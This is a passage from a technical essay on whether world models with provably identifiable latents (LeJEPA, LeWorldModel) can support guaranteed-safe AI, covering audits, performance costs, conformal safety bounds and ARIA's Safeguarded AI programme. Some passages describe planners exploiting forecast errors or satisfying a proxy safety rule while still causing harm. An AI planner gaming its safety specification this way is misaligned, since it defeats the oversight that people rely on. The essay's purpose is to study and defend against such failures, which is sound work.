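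Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing a theorem's conclusion instead of its assumptions. They can fit the linear map on a few labelled scenes, then check it on others. In the world where the cup's position is y³, a handful of extra scenes would show that the linear map fails. This is a post-hoc audit, but a small one, because it tests only one simple claim.

Klindt and colleagues ran a similar test on their annotated photographs. With linear probes, LeJEPA was the most accurate of five trained encoders on eight of the nine factors with enough examples. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks improved its accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is consistent with LeJEPA's guarantee. But the gains were in the same range for the encoders that no theorem covers, so the result isn't strong evidence for the guarantee.

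Engineers who want to use the latents to predict the effects of actions need more than labels for the state. They also have to try some actions and compare the outcomes with the model's forecasts. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which a theorem identifies the latents, but a causal model built on them misdescribes what the available actions do. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* treats learned latents as measurements, which researchers must evaluate for each causal task. For example, a latent may be accurate enough to monitor the knife but not to plan a movement around it.

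Engineers who apply training-time design to a real robot therefore still need an audit. DSReg doesn't remove this need, because it relies on LeJEPA's assumptions when it starts from LeJEPA's latents. The theorem is most useful for scenes that nobody has labelled, such as a knife sliding off the table, because it gives engineers a reason to expect the same linear map to work there. But that reason depends on the Gaussian and invertibility assumptions, and labels from ordinary scenes can't confirm that either assumption holds in the unlabelled ones.

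## What identifiability by design costs in performance, compute and flexibility

Engineers who build identifiable variables into a world model still have to do a small audit, so any drawbacks of training-time design come on top of that audit. The model may predict less accurately than an unconstrained one, or need more compute. The conditions of its theorem may rule out useful architectures and data sets. The model may also lag behind the strongest ones, because someone has to retrain or adapt each new model before a proof covers it. Researchers have measured accuracy and compute more often than flexibility or lag, and many of their comparisons change several things at once.

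### Reading factors from photographs

The best-matched evidence that identifiability by design sacrifices little performance comes from Klindt and colleagues, who trained LeJEPA, DINO and iBOT with the same architecture, images, code and schedule. In DINO and iBOT, a network learns to match the outputs of an averaged copy of itself. They tested all three encoders on ImageNet-X, a collection of annotated photographs. On the nine factors with enough examples, linear probes averaged an accuracy of 0.677 for LeJEPA, 0.628 for iBOT and 0.589 for DINO, compared with 0.545 for an untrained network and 0.5 for guessing. LeJEPA also did better than DINOv2 (0.656) and DINOv3 (0.645), which learned from hundreds of times more images.

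The margin may overstate LeJEPA's advantage, because the probes used only 64 numbers per image. For LeJEPA, these were the encoder's 64 outputs, where training applies the Gaussian penalty. For the other models, Klindt and colleagues compressed a 768-number representation to 64 principal components. They acknowledge that this discards more from DINO and iBOT than it would from LeJEPA's own 768-number representation, which has fewer effective dimensions. Probing the full representations could narrow or reverse the gap. The test shows no sign of reduced readability, but it can't reveal worse forecasting because it uses single photographs.

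DSReg's rotation discards no information. Rotating 192 latents takes about 37,000 multiplications per frame, which is negligible compared with the computation in a network with millions of parameters.

### Planning with 15 million parameters

LeWorldModel applies the same Gaussian penalty to a model that predicts the effects of actions. It has about 5 million parameters in its encoder and 10 million in its predictor, and it trains on one GPU in a few hours. Its main rival, DINO-WM, keeps a pretrained DINOv2 encoder frozen and trains only a predictor. LeWorldModel represents each frame with 192 numbers. According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), DINO-WM uses 384 numbers for each of 256 image patches, or about 98,000 per frame.

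This difference matters because planning requires many predictions. Both models plan with the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, predicts where each would lead, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal in latent space, and samples new sequences around them. With 30 rounds and five prediction steps per sequence, one plan takes 45,000 predictions. *LeWorldModel* reports planning times under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. The speed comes from the compact representation rather than the Gaussian penalty, since PLDM, an older model with compact latents and a different penalty, plans about as fast.

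On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96 per cent of trials, DINO-WM in 92 and PLDM in 78. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz, 2026) independently tested several models on ten sets of 50 trials per task. The tasks were Push-T, walking through a door (Two-Room), aligning a two-jointed arm (Reacher) and placing a cube with a robot arm (Cube).

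| Success rate, per cent | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 25.2 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 46.0 |
| LeWorldModel | 85.6 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 69.8 |
| DINO-WM | 99.8 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| Delta-JEPA | 99.8 | 86.0 | 94.2 | 80.2 |

LeWorldModel has an average success rate of 81 per cent and DINO-WM 83, so a small model trained from scratch roughly matches one that relies on a pretrained encoder. The raw scores on Cube understate the difference between them, because random actions already succeed in 46 per cent of trials. Of the possible improvement over random actions, LeWorldModel achieves 44 per cent and DINO-WM 60. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found that even doing nothing succeeded 56 per cent of the time in its version of the task, so it uses a score corrected for this as its main result.

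LeWorldModel did worst, relative to its rivals, on Two-Room, the simplest task. *LeWorldModel* suggests that the task has too little variety to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Yet a linear probe recovered the agent's position as accurately from LeWorldModel's latents as from those of PLDM, which planned better. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) kept LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor frozen, replaced the planner and added a readout of the final state. Average success on the four tasks rose from 77.5 to 94.8 per cent, and success on Two-Room reached 100 per cent. Planning time rose from 1.20 to 1.28 seconds per trial. Much of the shortfall therefore came from how the planner used the latents.

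### The same network with and without the Gaussian penalty

The strongest model in the table, *Delta-JEPA* (2026), has no Gaussian penalty. It prevents collapse by requiring that the robot's actions can be recovered from the change in the latents. The table doesn't isolate the effect of this choice, because Oberweger and colleagues trained Delta-JEPA themselves but used a released copy of LeWorldModel.

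A fairer comparison of the Gaussian penalty and Delta-JEPA's objective used simulated laser scans instead of images, with the same encoder design, predictor and data for both. The Gaussian version scored 12.8 percentage points higher on Push-T and 2.8 higher on Reacher, but 13.0 lower on Two-Room and 17.4 lower on Cube. In Push-T, a linear probe explained 89 per cent of the variation in the block's angle with the Gaussian penalty and 66 per cent with Delta-JEPA's objective. A small neural network recovered almost all of it from either, so the Gaussian penalty mainly made the angle easier to read with a linear probe.

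Results on real recordings were less favourable. Oberweger and colleagues trained both versions on scans from 1,999 episodes of people operating a robot remotely, then probed each for the state of the robot's gripper. The average position error was 5.5 centimetres with the Gaussian penalty and 2.1 without it, and the Gaussian version hardly encoded the gripper's orientation or opening width. An overseer whose specification mentioned either quantity would have been better off with the model without the penalty.

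None of these models was provably identifiable. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that the penalty constrains only the overall distribution of the latents, so it doesn't ensure that different images get different latents. LeWorldModel also has a nonlinear predictor, which the proof by Klindt and colleagues doesn't cover. Its scores therefore show how much performance is lost with LeJEPA's recipe, and a model that met every condition of the theorem might lose more.

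### Architectures and data that a theorem excludes

Identifiability conflicts with performance most clearly in the number of encoder outputs. LeJEPA's theorem requires one output for each true latent. Five numbers describe a goal in Push-T: two for the agent's position, two for the block's and one for the block's angle. But LeWorldModel's success on this task fell when its encoder had fewer than about 184 outputs. A model with an encoder small enough to satisfy the theorem would probably plan badly, at least with the present training method and planner.

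Encoder design is more flexible. Replacing LeWorldModel's vision transformer with ResNet-18, an older convolutional network, lowered success on Push-T only from 96 to 94 per cent. However, the transformer's last layer normalises each output vector in a way that interferes with the Gaussian penalty, so *LeWorldModel* adds a small projection after that layer.

Methods whose proofs require the model to reconstruct its observations may lose more performance. When LeWorldModel was also trained to reconstruct images, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96 to 86 per cent. This may be because reconstruction makes the encoder use capacity on visual details that don't matter for control.

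Engineers who want a proof to cover the whole encoder also give up pretrained encoders. On Cube, a linear probe's estimates of the gripper's rotation correlated with the true values at 0.83 for DINO-WM but only 0.12 for LeWorldModel. For the speed of the arm's joints, the figures were 0.76 and 0.10. PLDM uses a different penalty and did about as badly as LeWorldModel on both, so LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty is unlikely to be the main cause. DINO-WM's pretraining and its much larger representation are better explanations. If a proof relies on interventions or many environments, engineers must also collect that data.

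### Why disentangled models used to blur images

The belief that interpretable latents reduce accuracy comes largely from an older family of models. In 2017 Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced β-VAE, one of the methods that Locatello and colleagues later tested. For each image, β-VAE's loss is the reconstruction error plus β times a penalty for how far the distribution of the image's latents is from a standard Gaussian. Raising β can help separate the factors, but it also tends to blur the reconstructed images.

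The average penalty splits into two parts:

E[KL(q(ẑ|x) ‖ p(ẑ))] = I(x; ẑ) + KL(q(ẑ) ‖ p(ẑ)).

Here q(ẑ|x) is the distribution of latents for one image, q(ẑ) is their distribution over the whole data set, and p(ẑ) is the standard Gaussian. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and I(x; ẑ) is the information the latents carry about the image. β-VAE penalises that information directly, so a large β makes the latents lose detail about the image.

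LeJEPA's penalty resembles only the last term, since it compares the distribution of latents over the whole data set with a Gaussian. In a Gaussian world, an encoder that outputs the true latents brings this term to zero and loses no information about them. The old trade-off is therefore a poor guide to LeJEPA, though it remains relevant to methods that restrict how much information each latent can carry.

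### World models with physical structure

Recent work on physically structured models finds both benefits and drawbacks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a model that predicts selected physical variables directly. After about ten minutes of real interaction, the model could guide a robot to shape plasticine into forms that were not in the training data. Structure can reduce the data a model needs when engineers choose the right variables.

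*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that enforcing physical laws on pixels can be too restrictive, and that penalties for breaking them are hard to balance against prediction error. It also notes that a structured model may forecast rough trajectories well but produce poor images, while a video model may produce realistic frames in which objects vanish or gain momentum without cause. Judging models by image quality alone would therefore overstate how much structure reduces performance when a safety specification concerns where a knife moves.

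Peper and colleagues define what a physically interpretable model would have to achieve. Let v translate latents into physical variables, dyn be the model's prediction step and dyn_phys be the true physics. The model must satisfy

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)).

The definition requires that predicting first and then translating give the same answer as translating first and then applying the physics. An encoder that recovers the cup's position exactly would still fail this test if the predictor moved the cup wrongly. The definition also assumes a minimal list of variables that fully describes the environment, which engineers can write for a pole on a cart but hardly for a kitchen.

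Of the experiments on large models, the one by Cheng and colleagues with Nvidia's Cosmos 3 comes closest to measuring what a model loses when structure is imposed on it. Adding their sparse path from image to action helped the robot, but it succeeded less often when the action generator had to rely on that path alone.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Larger experiments on the drawbacks of design constraints have been done with language models. The two examples here were designed for interpretability and have no identifiability guarantee, so they show the drawbacks that constraining training can have, but not those of making identifiability provable.

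In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each task they tested, they then removed neurons and channels until only the smallest circuit that could do it remained. Across 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with the same overall loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

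Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If the same factor applied to world models, a three-hour training run would take 300 to 3,000 hours, which a laboratory could manage. But a plan that now takes one second to compute would take at least 100 seconds, which is too slow for a robot near a moving knife.

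Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, suggests a much smaller penalty. All the figures come from its maker, Guide Labs, which promotes interpretable AI. The model routes its predictions through a layer of concepts, about 33,000 of which have names from the start. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, this layer accounts for 4 per cent of the parameters. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of the scores of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The comparison doesn't control for training data or compute, so the gap combines the effect of the concept layer with that of less training.

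Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the layer at equal compute, over a thousandfold range. The company reports a small offset and concludes that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. This is better evidence, but the offset is a shift in the exponents of the scaling curves, and a constant difference in an exponent compounds as compute grows. The result is stronger evidence that the penalty is small over the range tested than that it stays constant for frontier models.

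The concept layer also needed far more labels than any audit does. Guide Labs built an automatic system that annotated more than a trillion tokens of text. Even so, the layer leaves some of the model's computation unnamed. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), in which the company's chief executive argues for its approach, reports about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned on its own, plus a residual component.

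### What an audit costs

An audit doesn't change the model's accuracy or speed, but it takes work, and getting labels can be a large part of that work. A simulator provides labels automatically, but a team working with a real robot would need extra sensors or human annotators.

Linear probes need very little compute. Sparse autoencoders need more, and their size depends on the number of features in the dictionary. Song and colleagues used 16,384 features on a small language model. An autoencoder with that many features for LeWorldModel's 192 latents would have 6.3 million weights, about two fifths as many as the whole world model.

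Expert time is harder to reduce. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they explained by hand. They had chosen those circuits because they looked simple, and the models were built to be easy to read. A dense model's larger circuits would take longer, and a specification for a kitchen could involve dozens of concepts. Automated tools may cut this time, but people would still have to check their explanations.

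After retraining, an auditor has to repeat some of this work. Labels describe scenes rather than models, so the auditor can run the new encoder on the old labelled scenes and refit the probes in minutes. The names of sparse-autoencoder features are harder to reuse. Adebayo points out that the features change even with the random seed, and uses this to argue for designing interpretability in. The auditor also has to retest explanations of how the predictor uses a variable.

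A linearly identifiable encoder makes each repeat of the audit easier, since about 200 accurately labelled scenes would be enough for 192 outputs. However, building in identifiability means the developer needs extra training compute for every new version, and users get lower accuracy or slower planning every time the model runs.

### Scale and lag

No identifiable world model appears to have been tested at frontier scale. Klindt and colleagues trained their natural-image encoders only on ImageNet and used synthetic data for their tests with thousands of latents. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, while the model from which Meta distilled DINOv3 has 7 billion. The matched comparisons that favour LeJEPA were all made at small scale, where training an encoder from scratch takes little compute.

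An auditor with access to a frontier model's latents can start work as soon as its developers finish training it. A team that wants a proof of identifiability has to train a comparable model under the theorem's conditions or attach an identifiable map to the existing one. Attaching a map avoids most of the delay of training a new model, but only if the frozen encoder retains the information the theorem requires. Training LeJEPA and DINO on the same billion images and probing their full representations would test whether LeJEPA's lead on ImageNet-X holds at a larger scale.

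## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals need from a world model's variables

Even if a larger test confirmed LeJEPA's lead, accuracy alone would not show that a world model is safe to rely on. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) explains that an error in a model's observations, memory, dynamics or planning can lead to an unsafe decision and persist through later updates. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI therefore require a numerical bound on the risk.

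### The framework and its levels

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the three components of such a proposal. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification assigns each pair of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the knife stays put. The verifier computes or bounds that number. A set of distributions is useful when nobody knows the right probabilities. If a person might reach across the table, the model can include several ways of reaching, and the verifier has to check them all.

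The world model should also cover every future effect that matters to the specification. A model that can't detect whether wax is overheating, like the one Kim and colleagues tested with a colour camera, fails this condition no matter how well people understand its latents.

A safety proof about a world model applies to the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model should be safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by noting that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world. A world model at least makes these assumptions explicit, so that a regulator can challenge them. They also expect that a world model will often be easier to interpret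 than a policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for winning.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; the training data and the system's design contain hidden assumptions |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it finds human-made models credible |
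| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The scale has no entry for an audited black-box simulator or an identifiable encoder, so placing them takes inference. The audited simulator most plausibly belongs at Level 1, because Level 3 requires a causal model that experts have audited in full, and probes cover only the concepts somebody tested. A LeJEPA encoder with a neural predictor probably belongs at Level 1 too. The theorem relates its latents to the world's variables, but the dynamics are still in an unaudited network.

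An identifiable model could reach a higher level if people could write down its dynamics. In the linear worlds that Zhang and colleagues studied, training recovers the matrices that describe how the state changes and what each action does. Once labels have fixed the rotation, an expert could check that pushing the cup moves the cup and not the knife. Those dynamics might qualify for Level 3 while the encoder stayed at Level 1, since Dalrymple and colleagues allow one system to mix levels. An auditor could also try to extract equations from a black-box network, but would have to show that the network follows them wherever the verifier relies on them.

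Specifications have a separate scale, from 0 to 7. At Level 4, a logical formula refers to human concepts through neural components that have learned to recognise them. A rule that uses a fitted probe to measure the distance between two objects would be at this level, however the engineers trained the world model. For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier of at least Level 8 out of 10, which can calculate how much it has left unchecked. Testing a probe on held-out scenes is well below that level.

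### From a recovered variable to a human concept

Identifiability theorems are about recovering the variables that generated the observations, and "harm" may not be one of them. The definition of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch depends on two things added to a causal model: a utility for each outcome, and a default utility that represents what people would normally expect. Under this definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one.

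Suppose the robot pushes the cup, and the knife falls and cuts someone. Let the utility be 0.2 for a cut and 1 for no injury, with a default of 0.9. The push caused harm if a gentler push would have left the knife on the table. If the knife would have fallen whatever the robot did, the push did not cause harm, even though the positions and the injury are the same. An encoder that recovered every position exactly would still not supply the utilities or the default, which are judgements people have to make. The comparison with a gentler push also requires a model that accurately predicts the results of actions the robot did not take.

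Engineers can use a simpler proxy, such as a minimum distance between the cup and the knife. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies tend to fail under strong optimisation. A planner could keep that distance and still push a plate into the knife.

Engineers could also build the model from parts whose meaning they already know. Suppose they write a quantum-chemistry simulator by hand and let a learning algorithm choose only the initial state and the rules that translate simulated states into observations. They hope to find a diamond by looking for carbon atoms in the right arrangement. But a sufficiently detailed chemistry simulation can contain a working computer. The algorithm might choose an initial state in which the simulated atoms form a computer that predicts the observations by some other method, and translation rules that read off the computer's output. The forecasts could be excellent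 even though the simulated atoms did not correspond to atoms in the world.

This thought experiment needs an impractical amount of computing power, but a similar problem can arise in ordinary models. If engineers reserve some latents for the knife, training may use them to store anything that reduces the prediction error. A restriction prevents this only if it leaves the optimiser no other way to reduce that error. Convolutional networks achieve this for one property, because their convolutional layers must process a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. LeJEPA instead uses its objective to exclude unintended solutions other than rotations.

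### A minimum distance between the cup and the knife

Klindt and colleagues prove that if the learned latents are a rotation of the true ones, and rotating the state doesn't change the cost of a plan, then planning in the learned latents gives the same actions at the same cost as planning in the true ones. Read strictly, this condition means that a state's cost can depend only on its distance from the origin. They extend the result to goals by rotating the goal as well, which leaves its distance from the state unchanged. A planner that receives its goal as an image meets this requirement automatically, because the same encoder processes the goal and the current observation. The theorem assumes that the model already has the right dynamics for the robot's actions, which LeJEPA's theorem does not prove.

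Costs that single out a particular latent are different. Klindt and colleagues note that a quadratic cost written in the learned coordinates corresponds to a different cost in the true ones. In the 45-degree example, y1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and y2 = (z1 − z2)/√2, where z1 is the cup's position and z2 is the knife's. Suppose an engineer believes y2 is the knife's position and penalises y2² to keep the knife near its usual place. The penalty is actually (z1 − z2)²/2, so the planner will favour plans that bring the cup and the knife closer together.

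A minimum-distance rule has the same problem. Suppose both objects have the same average position along the table and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so that z1 − z2 is the gap between them in units of 10 centimetres. A rule that the gap must be at least 5 centimetres is then |z1 − z2| ≥ 0.5. If the engineer mistakes y1 and y2 for the two positions, the verifier will check |y1 − y2| ≥ 0.5. Since y1 − y2 = √2·z2, it will check whether the knife is at least 3.5 centimetres from its own average position. When both objects are 10 centimetres to the right of that position, the true gap is zero, but the verifier calculates 14 centimetres and approves. Only four of the infinitely many rotations and reflections of two latents leave this rule unchanged.

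The engineer can solve this part of the problem with labelled states, by measuring the gap in a few scenes and fitting a linear map from the latents to the gap, which here gives √2·y2. This takes only about as many exact measurements as there are latents, and nobody has to label the two positions separately. The fit also partly checks the theorem's conclusion, because the squares of the weights must add up to 2 if the latents are a rotation of the true ones. With separated latents from DSReg, the engineer would only need to name the two latents and find their signs and scale.

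To see how much safety the fitted rule provides, suppose the planner accepts a step only if the model forecasts a gap of at least 10 centimetres, which leaves a margin of 0.5 in standardised units. Suppose also that the forecast gap has a mean squared error of 0.01 on held-out steps.

1. A step can break the rule only if the forecast is wrong by more than 0.5, so that the squared error exceeds 0.25.
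2. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds a given value with probability at most its mean divided by that value. Here that is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, or 4 per cent of steps.
3. If each step succeeds with probability at least 0.96 given that the earlier ones did, a ten-step plan succeeds with probability at least 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 per cent.

This is Dalrymple and colleagues' formula with ε = 0.04 and n = 10. It would not be acceptable to anyone standing next to the robot, even though a typical forecast error is only about a centimetre.

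The true failure rate may be far lower. If the errors followed a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, an error above 0.5 would occur in fewer than one step in a million. But the forecast would have the same mean squared error, 0.01, if it were perfect in 96 per cent of steps and wrong by 0.5 in the rest, perhaps whenever the knife was sliding.

The 4 per cent figure also applies only to steps that resemble the held-out data. A planner searches for plans that look good, and some look good because the model has overestimated a gap. If 4 per cent of the 300 action sequences in each round of LeWorldModel's planning had a large error in the first step, about 12 would be flawed. The planner would tend to choose one of those if passing close to the knife was the quickest route to the goal.

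LeJEPA's theorem bounds only the part of the forecast error that comes from the encoder. In the earlier example world, where each latent correlates with its next value at 0.9, chance alone gives the next gap a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.38. Even a perfect model would have this mean squared error, which is too large for Markov's inequality to give a useful bound. Unless actions make the world more predictable, an error of 0.01 requires a correlation of at least 0.9975. At that correlation, the theorem's bound on nonlinear error is about 200 times the excess loss, so training has to be extremely close to its optimum. Using frames closer together raises the correlation, but a plan of the same duration then has more steps that can fail.

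### What a stronger guarantee takes

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, replace the average error with a calibrated bound. They train a model with much the same recipe as LeWorldModel and then use conformal prediction, a method that turns a sample of past errors into a limit on future ones:

1. They run the model on n recorded transitions that they kept out of training, and score each forecast error relative to the size of error expected in that situation.
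2. For a plan of T steps with a total failure probability of δ, they allow each step δ/T. They rank the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ/T), rounded up. This score sets the size of an ellipsoid of possible errors around each forecast.
3. The planner calculates how these errors could build up over the plan. It must keep every state that could result away from the forbidden region and within the range of the calibration data.
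4. A small network judges from the latents whether a state is forbidden. They set its threshold with labelled violations, so that it mistakes only a small share of similar violations for safe states.

The ellipsoids turn a single forecast into a set of possible next states, much as in the definition of guaranteed-safe AI. However, a small failure probability requires a lot of data. Allowing a 5 per cent chance of failure over ten steps means allowing 0.5 per cent per step, which takes at least 199 calibration transitions. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the list and the ellipsoid becomes infinite. Allowing one failure in a million plans would take about ten million transitions. The network in step 4 can also make mistakes, so a complete guarantee has to include them in the total failure probability.

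The guarantee assumes that forecast errors under the planner's control are statistically interchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by collecting transitions from randomised runs with varied starting points and goals. They also require the planner to stay within the range of the data, which helps, but they represent that range by another ellipsoid, which can't have a hole where data are missing. If the robot never placed the cup against the knife during data collection, states with the cup in that position could still lie near the ellipsoid's centre.

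This method doesn't need identifiable latents, because the labelled violations connect the latents to the rule and the calibration covers whatever errors the model makes. LeJEPA's Gaussian penalty helps modestly, since an ellipsoid describes a Gaussian cloud of latents well. In simulated and physical tasks, including handling deformable objects, the method was safer and reached its goals more often than the baselines.

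### The same rule on an audited model

Engineers could also apply the rule to a model that no identifiability theorem covers. An auditor would measure the gap in labelled scenes and fit a probe to the latents. If the forecast gap again has a mean squared error of 0.01, the same margin again gives 4 per cent per step and 66 per cent over ten steps. Conformal calibration also works the same way. The two cases differ in what people may conclude about scenes without labels.

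An auditor who tested the twisted encoder only on ordinary scenes, where its latents are almost the true positions, would take the difference between the two latents as the gap. If the cup and the knife then touched 15 centimetres from their usual places, the turn would be about 122 degrees and the probe would give a gap of 26 centimetres. LeJEPA's objective rules out this encoder when the theorem's assumptions hold, but an auditor has to find the fault by labelling scenes where the objects are away from their usual places.

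| What the rule depends on | Identifiable model | Audited model |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map gives the gap in every scene | Proved if training succeeds in a world that meets the theorem's assumptions | Tested in the labelled scenes |
| Engineers know that map | Requires about as many labelled scenes as latents | Requires enough labelled scenes to fit and test a probe |
| Forecasts respond correctly to actions | Proved only for special cases, such as linear worlds with varied actions | Tested for the actions somebody tried |
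| Errors stay small in states that the planner chooses | Unproved | Unproved |
| A gap of 5 centimetres prevents harm | A human judgement | A human judgement |

The first row shows the main advantage of identifiability, although images alone can't confirm the assumptions behind it. With either model, an auditor must also check that the predictor uses the gap as the probe reads it, but several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests.

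Identifiability could also save work when engineers replace a model. Two LeJEPA encoders that meet the theorem's conditions differ only by a rotation. Engineers could find that rotation by running both encoders on the same unlabelled images, then carry the rule over to the new model without measuring any gaps again. This would save little work for a rule about distances, since the old labelled scenes are still available. It would save more if the original labels came from a sensor the engineers no longer have.

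### Asking for variables in words

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model, the Scientist AI Predictor, whose variables are named from the start. Each variable is a true-or-false statement in ordinary language, such as "the cup is within five centimetres of the knife". The model estimates the probability of any statement given others, so an overseer could ask about harm directly instead of defining it in terms of objects' positions.

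A model trained on text might report what people would say instead of what is true. The proposed training data therefore distinguish "someone claimed that the knife is safe" from "the knife is safe". People's claims are treated as evidence, and to explain them the model has to estimate whether the underlying statement is true. A second component, the Explainer, generates further statements that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor assigns each of these a probability. Before the system releases an answer or takes an action, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much this would increase the odds of a specified harm, and blocks it if the increase is too large.

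The safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that systematically underestimates harm. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained candidates with any given level of training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could increase it a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous Predictor would need many coordinated errors and training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. They haven't measured either number for a real system.

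The proposal narrows the gap between variables and concepts, but it doesn't prove that a statement inside the model means what an English speaker would take it to mean. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a premise that needs empirical support. They also acknowledge that the model might contain knowledge it can't put into words, so the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved". Their theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, a robot that had never seen the knife slide could make an honest mistake about it. An auditor could test the Predictor's answers against labelled scenes, as with a probe, but would face the same difficulty with unlabelled ones.

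### Verifying, reading or writing the model

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, objects to training a system first and verifying it afterwards, because both the environment and the system's behaviour keep changing. He proposes that agents learn a world model and verify it at the same time, while measuring how far its simplified states depart from the real environment. In his example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

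In the cup and knife example, such a verifier could refuse plans that enter poorly covered states, which would address a weakness of both models in the table. It would still need a reliable way to recognise a collision. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and notes that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution.

Some alignment researchers believe that reading an AI's world model would be enough, even if its plans and goals remained opaque. People could then define objectives using the model's own concepts of "knife" and "injury", and train a new agent to pursue them. These researchers are optimistic largely because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that efficient predictors tend to arrive at the same concepts as people. They also argue that many parts of an agent need to use its world model, so the model should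 have a consistent format. If both claims are right, a post-hoc audit might recover most of what a safety specification needs.

Critics reply that several representations could roughly match one human concept, and that training determines which of them a model develops. Even if a strong version of the hypothesis is true, people might not understand every concept an AI uses. The first objection is a reason to influence training instead of waiting to inspect the trained model.

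*Research Agenda* (September 2025) proposes a finished world model with no neural latents. It aims for a process that compresses large amounts of data into the shortest possible description in a language people can read, such as Python. People could then study the resulting symbolic world model like a large body of code. Because Python can express any computation, the program could in principle still contain an opaque predictor, as in the quantum-chemistry example. *Research Agenda* argues that a neural network's parameters would take up too much space for such a program to be the shortest description. This argument depends on the world having a simple hierarchical structure. Work on one of the agenda's three subproblems, assembling suitable data sets, has barely begun.

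A less ambitious route is to have engineers specify the structure. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes causal models that combine explicit constraints, probabilities and causal links, and illustrates them with hazards in autonomous driving. Such models could come close to Level 3 for a well-understood task, but a camera-based robot would still need an encoder to map its images to a state of the causal model.

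### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs the best-known programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned to pay a team, as part of the programme, to develop AI systems that could build and verify world models, but it halted its search for the team in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme would instead expand its toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

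In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, published a revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools. It also stopped relying on timely international agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers", and now aims to make society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature.

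ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and says that its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged. These decisions are not evidence that guaranteed-safe AI is technically impossible, nor do they show that frontier models can now produce trustworthy world models of homes or cities. Better models may write more proofs, but making proofs easier to produce does not ensure that they are about the right latents.

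The move to cybersecurity avoids most of the problem of identifying variables. A programming language defines what each variable in a program is, so a verifier for a firewall doesn't have to infer the contents of a packet from a picture. Success there would show that AI can make formal verification much easier, but it would provide little evidence about whether learned latents can support a rule about a cup and a knife. The programme will face that question again if it reaches robots in human environments, which Ammann lists among possible later applications.

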